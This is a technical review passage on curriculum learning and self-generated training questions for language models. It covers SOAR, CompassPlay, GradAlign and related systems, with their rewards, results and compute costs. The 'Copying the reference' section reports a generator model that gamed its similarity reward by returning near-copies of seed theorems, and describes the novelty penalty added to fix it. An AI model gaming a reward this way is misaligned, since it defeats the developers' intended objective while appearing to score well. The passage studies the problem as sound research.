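*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used learning progress to choose among a fixed set of tasks. At each step, the algorithm picked a task, trained a network on a batch of examples from it, and measured the network's progress. The algorithm became more likely to pick tasks that had produced more progress per unit of time.

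Their simplest measure, *prediction gain*, is the fall in the network's loss, or prediction error, on the batch it has just trained on:

prediction gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′),

where x is the batch, and θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after training. But a network can reduce its loss on one batch by fitting peculiarities that other batches don't share. Graves and colleagues prove that, for small training steps with learning rate α, the expected prediction gain is

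α · (squared length of the average gradient + variance of the gradient).

Only the first term measures progress on the task as a whole. If two tasks produce equal progress, prediction gain is higher for the one with noisier gradients. Measuring the loss on a second batch from the same task removes this bias but makes individual measurements noisier.

Another option is to measure the loss on the developer's target task. Graves and colleagues found this measure also noisy, and they point out that early in training a network may be unable to improve on a hard target task, however useful its practice is.

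In one experiment, the network had to read a sequence and repeat it a given number of times, with 169 combinations of length and repetitions. It learned nothing when trained only on the hardest combination. Choosing tasks by prediction gain or by progress on the hardest task was somewhat faster than choosing uniformly. Choosing them by the squared length of the gradient, an approximation of prediction gain that takes less computation, was much slower, which shows that a large update is not necessarily useful.

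*Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) trained the teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher chose starting positions or goals for a solver that was learning a target task. It lost one point per step until the solver reached a set score on the target task, and it also received the change in the solver's score after each choice. This second term doesn't change which teaching policy is best, but it gives the teacher earlier feedback on whether a choice helped. Adding it raised the area under the solver's learning curve from 20.25 to 26.54 in a four-room grid world, and from 16.52 to 34.55 in a reaching task for a simulated robot arm.

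### SOAR: training throwaway copies of the solver

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, applied this idea to a language model that writes its own questions. Their system, SOAR, is meant for problems that a model almost never solves and so cannot learn from directly. They collected mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, failed in all 128 attempts, and set half aside for testing. For the MATH dataset, this left 359 training problems and 360 test problems.

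The generator and solver start as copies of the same model, and the generator never sees the hard problems. One round runs as follows:

1. The generator writes 256 questions with answers, which the algorithm divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on it separately for ten steps, using eight questions per step.
3. Every copy attempts the same 64 hard problems, drawn from the training half.
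4. A set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before the ten steps. All 64 questions in the set receive this reward, and the generator trains on it.
5. The algorithm discards the copies and starts the next round from the same solver. But if the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best set replaces the solver.

Sundaram and colleagues call the replacement in step 5 a *promotion*. The algorithm promotes the copy with the median score for that set, not the highest, to reduce the role of luck. The generator's reward drops after a promotion because its questions now have to improve a better solver. No run had more than four promotions.

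Suppose the solver gets 1 of the 64 hard problems right, and after practicing on one set of questions, its four copies get 1, 2, 2 and 3 right. Their average is 2, so the reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. An average improvement of one problem is therefore enough to exceed the promotion threshold. Every question in a set gets the same reward, so a useless question in a good set is rewarded as much as the questions that helped.

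SOAR uses problems like maze D, which a pass-rate reward would ignore, to test whether easier practice is working. The model may still be able to solve a problem after failing it 128 times. If the true pass rate is 0.25%, all 128 attempts will fail about 73% of the time, and 32 new attempts will include at least one success about 8% of the time. Sundaram and colleagues explain that this is why the untrained model solves some of the test problems.

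### What SOAR's questions achieved

To test the questions separately from the solver SOAR had trained, Sundaram and colleagues trained new solvers on the hard problems plus various additional questions. The table gives pass@32, the percentage of test problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. HARP and OlympiadBench are other collections of competition problems. SOAR never trained on OlympiadBench, so that column gives results first for questions from the MATH runs, then for questions from the HARP runs.

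| Training questions | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| With questions from SOAR's promoted sets | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 / 12.0 |
| With 128 new questions from SOAR's generator | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 / 11.1 |
| With 128 questions from a generator rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| With 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

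Questions from the promoted sets raised scores by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP (before rounding) over training on the hard problems alone. Most of the test problems remained unsolved, and accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP.

Extra computation does not obviously explain the gain. When Sundaram and colleagues quadrupled the number of attempts per problem in direct training on MATH, pass@32 reached only 12.4%, but this control used much less computation than SOAR. Training one solver took about 12 hours on eight GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, and four times that is under 400. A SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, or over 1,500 GPU-hours, and its 200 rounds involved up to 3,200 short training runs of the solver.

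Solvers also improved when trained on questions from the untrained generator, and on MATH and HARP some of them did about as well as solvers trained on SOAR's questions. Training the generator mainly made good results more reliable. It did not make the generator better at solving the hard problems itself, so writing useful practice questions and solving the target problems appear to be separate abilities.

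### The comparison with a difficulty reward

Sundaram and colleagues call the alternative reward in the table "learnability", but they use Absolute Zero's formula, not p(1 − p). They estimate the pass rate from 32 attempts, so the expected reward is highest at a pass rate of about 11%, whereas p(1 − p) is highest at 50%. The experiment therefore does not test learnability as Rutherford and colleagues define it.

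Rewarding difficulty reduced the variety of questions far more than SOAR's reward did. The *Vendi score* estimates how many effectively distinct items a sample contains. For samples of 128 questions, it was 34.91 for the untrained generator, 31.99 for SOAR's generators on MATH, 34.66 for those on HARP, and 10.82 for the generators rewarded for difficulty. One of the three difficulty-rewarded generators collapsed, and solvers trained on its questions made little or no progress on any of the three test sets. At least one of the other two wrote useful questions. Results on MATH therefore varied more for the difficulty-rewarded generators, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 3.7 for SOAR's.

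But the difficulty reward in this experiment lacked the safeguards it has in Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The generator received the same prompt every time, wrote the answers to its own problems without any check, and was not penalized for repeating itself. SOAR's reward preserved variety without a separate term for it, which is an advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that it would beat a difficulty reward with a repetition penalty and reliable answers.

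### Useful questions with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check samples of the generated questions:

| Source of questions | Well-posed | Fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Generator rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR's promoted sets | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Only about a third of the questions that had helped the solver came with a correct answer. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a solver that has stopped improving, the structure and variety of the questions matter more than correct answers. The comparison with the difficulty-rewarded questions cannot establish this, because those questions were also much less varied. A direct test would be to correct the answers to SOAR's questions and train the solver on them again.

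The finding also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experiment, in which repairing R-Zero's invalid questions raised the solver's score by more than three points. One possible explanation is that the two systems' wrong answers come from different sources. R-Zero's wrong pseudo-labels reinforce mistakes the solver already makes often. A wrong answer from SOAR's generator may match none of the solver's attempts, and then no mistake earns the full reward.

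SOAR also limits the damage from a bad set of questions. If training on the set makes the solver worse, the set earns a negative reward and the algorithm discards the damaged copies of the solver. This may be why SOAR worked with a filter that checked only the format of the questions, while Pu and colleagues, whose system made every update to the solver permanent, saw self-play collapse without a validity filter.

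### Estimating progress from a gradient

*CompassPlay* replaces SOAR's trial training runs with a calculation. It starts with a set of reference problems whose solutions are known. Let L_ref(θ) be the solver's average loss on those solutions, which is low when the solver assigns them high probability. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on one generated task, paired with a verified solution. A small training step of size η on that task changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, and the progress it makes on the reference problems is

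U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg).

For a small step, the change in a function is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in its inputs. If g_ref is the gradient of L_ref, then

L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η (g · g_ref).

Substituting this into the first equation gives

U ≈ η (g · g_ref).

The dot product g · g_ref is positive when a step that helps with the generated task also helps with the reference problems. The approximation leaves out terms of order η², so it applies only to small steps.

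For example, take a model with two parameters, a reference gradient of (1, 0) and a step size of 0.01. The three tasks below could all have the same pass rate.

| Task | Gradient | Dot product | Estimated fall in reference loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related to the reference | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Partly related, with a large gradient | (3, 6) | 3 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| In conflict with the reference | (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.01 | −0.45 |

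CompassPlay rewards the generator with the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients. This departs from the derivation, under which the second task is the most useful. CompassPlay uses the cosine because a generator could raise the dot product just by writing tasks with large gradients, and Graves and colleagues had found gradient size to be a poor guide. In a comparison with one run each, the cosine finished 2.3 points ahead of the dot product on coding and 3.0 ahead on mathematics. The dot product had led on mathematics until about step 160 of 200, so the evidence for the cosine is limited.

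The calculation also assumes a training step that imitates a verified solution, whereas the solver learns by reinforcement learning from its own attempts. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by comparing policy gradients, but it uses the comparison to select existing problems, not to train a generator. It proves that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the expected length of a problem's gradient but not its direction when each answer is either right or wrong. In a *CompassPlay* experiment that used policy gradients for both the generated tasks and the reference, a run took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93, and accuracy was lower at an equal budget.

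### Results on code and mathematics

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's training loop, with one 7-billion-parameter coding model as both generator and solver, and changed only the generator's reward. The reference set was 32 fixed MATH problems with their solutions, and the generator's prompts never included them. All the generated tasks were still about programs. A task could earn the new reward only if the solver sometimes solved it.

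| Generator's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 46.63 | 40.54 | – |
| None, only the solver's objective (one run) | 55.01 | 48.03 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's | 56.91 | 47.72 | 71 |
| CompassPlay's | 58.41 | 50.37 | 95 |

CompassPlay's gradient alignment reward beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.50 points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics, with three runs of each method. The coding gain is large compared with the variation between runs, but the mathematics gain is less certain because CompassPlay's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.87 points. CompassPlay's reward also had information about mathematics that Absolute Zero's lacked.

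On mathematics, Absolute Zero's reward did no better than giving the generator no reward, though the no-reward result comes from a single run. The unrewarded generator still changed during training because it shared its parameters with the solver. This result adds to the evidence from earlier experiments that the difficulty reward contributes little.

CompassPlay's lead shrinks when the methods are given equal computation. At 40 GPU-hours, training with Absolute Zero's reward produced higher scores on both coding and mathematics. At 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 0.96 points on coding and 0.67 on mathematics. Gradient alignment makes each step take about 37% longer, so CompassPlay completes fewer steps in the same GPU time and has to improve the solver more per step.

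A CompassPlay step still takes only about one-eleventh as much compute as a SOAR round. In a reimplementation of SOAR on the same model, 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95. The difference is mainly due to the 16 separate training runs in each SOAR round. Those runs produced only two to four distinct reward values for 256 generated tasks, whereas CompassPlay scores every eligible task individually.

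The accuracy comparison is less informative because it relies on a single run of the reimplemented SOAR, with a tenth of the original number of rounds and five changes to the method. For instance, the solver copies made one attempt at each practice problem instead of 32. The run left the model worse than it began, at 42.15 on coding and 33.16 on mathematics.

### Copying the reference

A second experiment, on theorem proving in Lean, exposed a new way to exploit the reward. It used Bailey and colleagues' target theorems. The generator saw a *seed*, a target theorem that the solver had already proved, and wrote a new theorem based on it. The gradient for the seed's proof served as the reference, since there was no separate set of reference solutions.

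The generator learned to return the seed with little or no change. A copy has nearly the same proof as the seed, so the cosine between their gradients is close to 1. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. When the generator's reward was based on difficulty instead, the share was under 1% from round 40 onwards. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% differed from their seeds only in names and spacing.

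The remedy multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine · (1 − J).

J is the number of distinct tokens that the theorem and its seed share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two together. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and J = 0.9 earns 0.95 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.095, while a less closely aligned theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and J = 0.3 earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. With the factor 1 − J, near-copies fell below 0.5% between rounds 60 and 150. The factor compares only wording, so like R-Zero's repetition penalty, it could miss the same idea in different words.

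After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. With the combined reward, it had reached 2,010 by round 93, using 40% fewer GPU-hours than it needed with the difficulty reward. Progress was slow by then, so a lead of only 21 targets corresponded to many rounds of training. Each method had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance.

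The generator in the coding experiment could not copy the reference problems because it never saw them. Sundaram and colleagues likewise kept example questions out of SOAR's prompt because the generator often copied them in early tests. Yet showing the generator an unsolved target helped most in Bailey and colleagues' system, which did not reward similarity to the target's solution. A generator can apparently benefit from seeing a target, but also rewarding it for resembling the target makes copying the easiest strategy.

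### The need for reference problems

Both SOAR and CompassPlay need trusted problems that represent what the solver should learn, and someone who has such problems may have simpler options. In SOAR's experiments, adding 128 real MATH problems to the hard ones worked better on MATH and OlympiadBench than adding the generated questions, and about as well on HARP. Adding the generated questions raised pass@32 on HARP to 12.3%, while adding 128 real HARP problems raised it only to 8.7%. SOAR is therefore most useful when suitable easier problems are unavailable. The CompassPlay experiments did not test whether adding the 32 reference problems to the training data would have produced a similar gain.

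The choice of reference problems also determines what counts as progress. A task that teaches a valuable but unrelated skill gets no reward, and a poorly chosen reference set rewards the generator for the wrong tasks. Neither SOAR nor CompassPlay gives a task credit for preparing the solver to learn something later, because SOAR tests the solver after ten steps (somewhat more after a promotion) and CompassPlay considers a single small step.

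Jana and colleagues also object that SOAR's reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. If no set of questions enables the solver to answer another target within ten steps, every set earns about zero and the generator has nothing to learn from. Their system, GASP, instead rewards the generator by pass rate. The reward peaks at 50% for the easier variant of a hard problem and at 10% for the harder question built on it.

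It is also unclear whether these methods would work as well on stronger models. SOAR's experiments used one model with 3 billion parameters, and CompassPlay's used two with 7 billion each. A more capable solver would need harder reference problems with reliable answers, and every trial run or gradient would take more compute.

A stronger model can provide a signal that takes less compute. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a generator plant bugs in real software and compares the solver with a fixed, more capable model, which acts much like PAIRED's antagonist. The generator earns a reward if its bug qualifies for training. A bug qualifies if the solver fails all four attempts and the stronger model succeeds in at least two, or if the solver sometimes succeeds but less often than the stronger model. In the first case, the solver learns from the stronger model's repairs, so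 even a bug that resembles maze D can be useful.

In a preliminary test, the solver failed every attempt in 47 of 63 groups, and the stronger model fixed 17 of those 47 bugs at least once. After full training, the solver's success rate on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. It reached 29.9% when the stronger model supplied repairs but the generator kept its usual difficulty reward. In this system, the generator's reward depends only on whether a bug qualifies for training. Liang and colleagues do not measure how much the solver learns from each bug.
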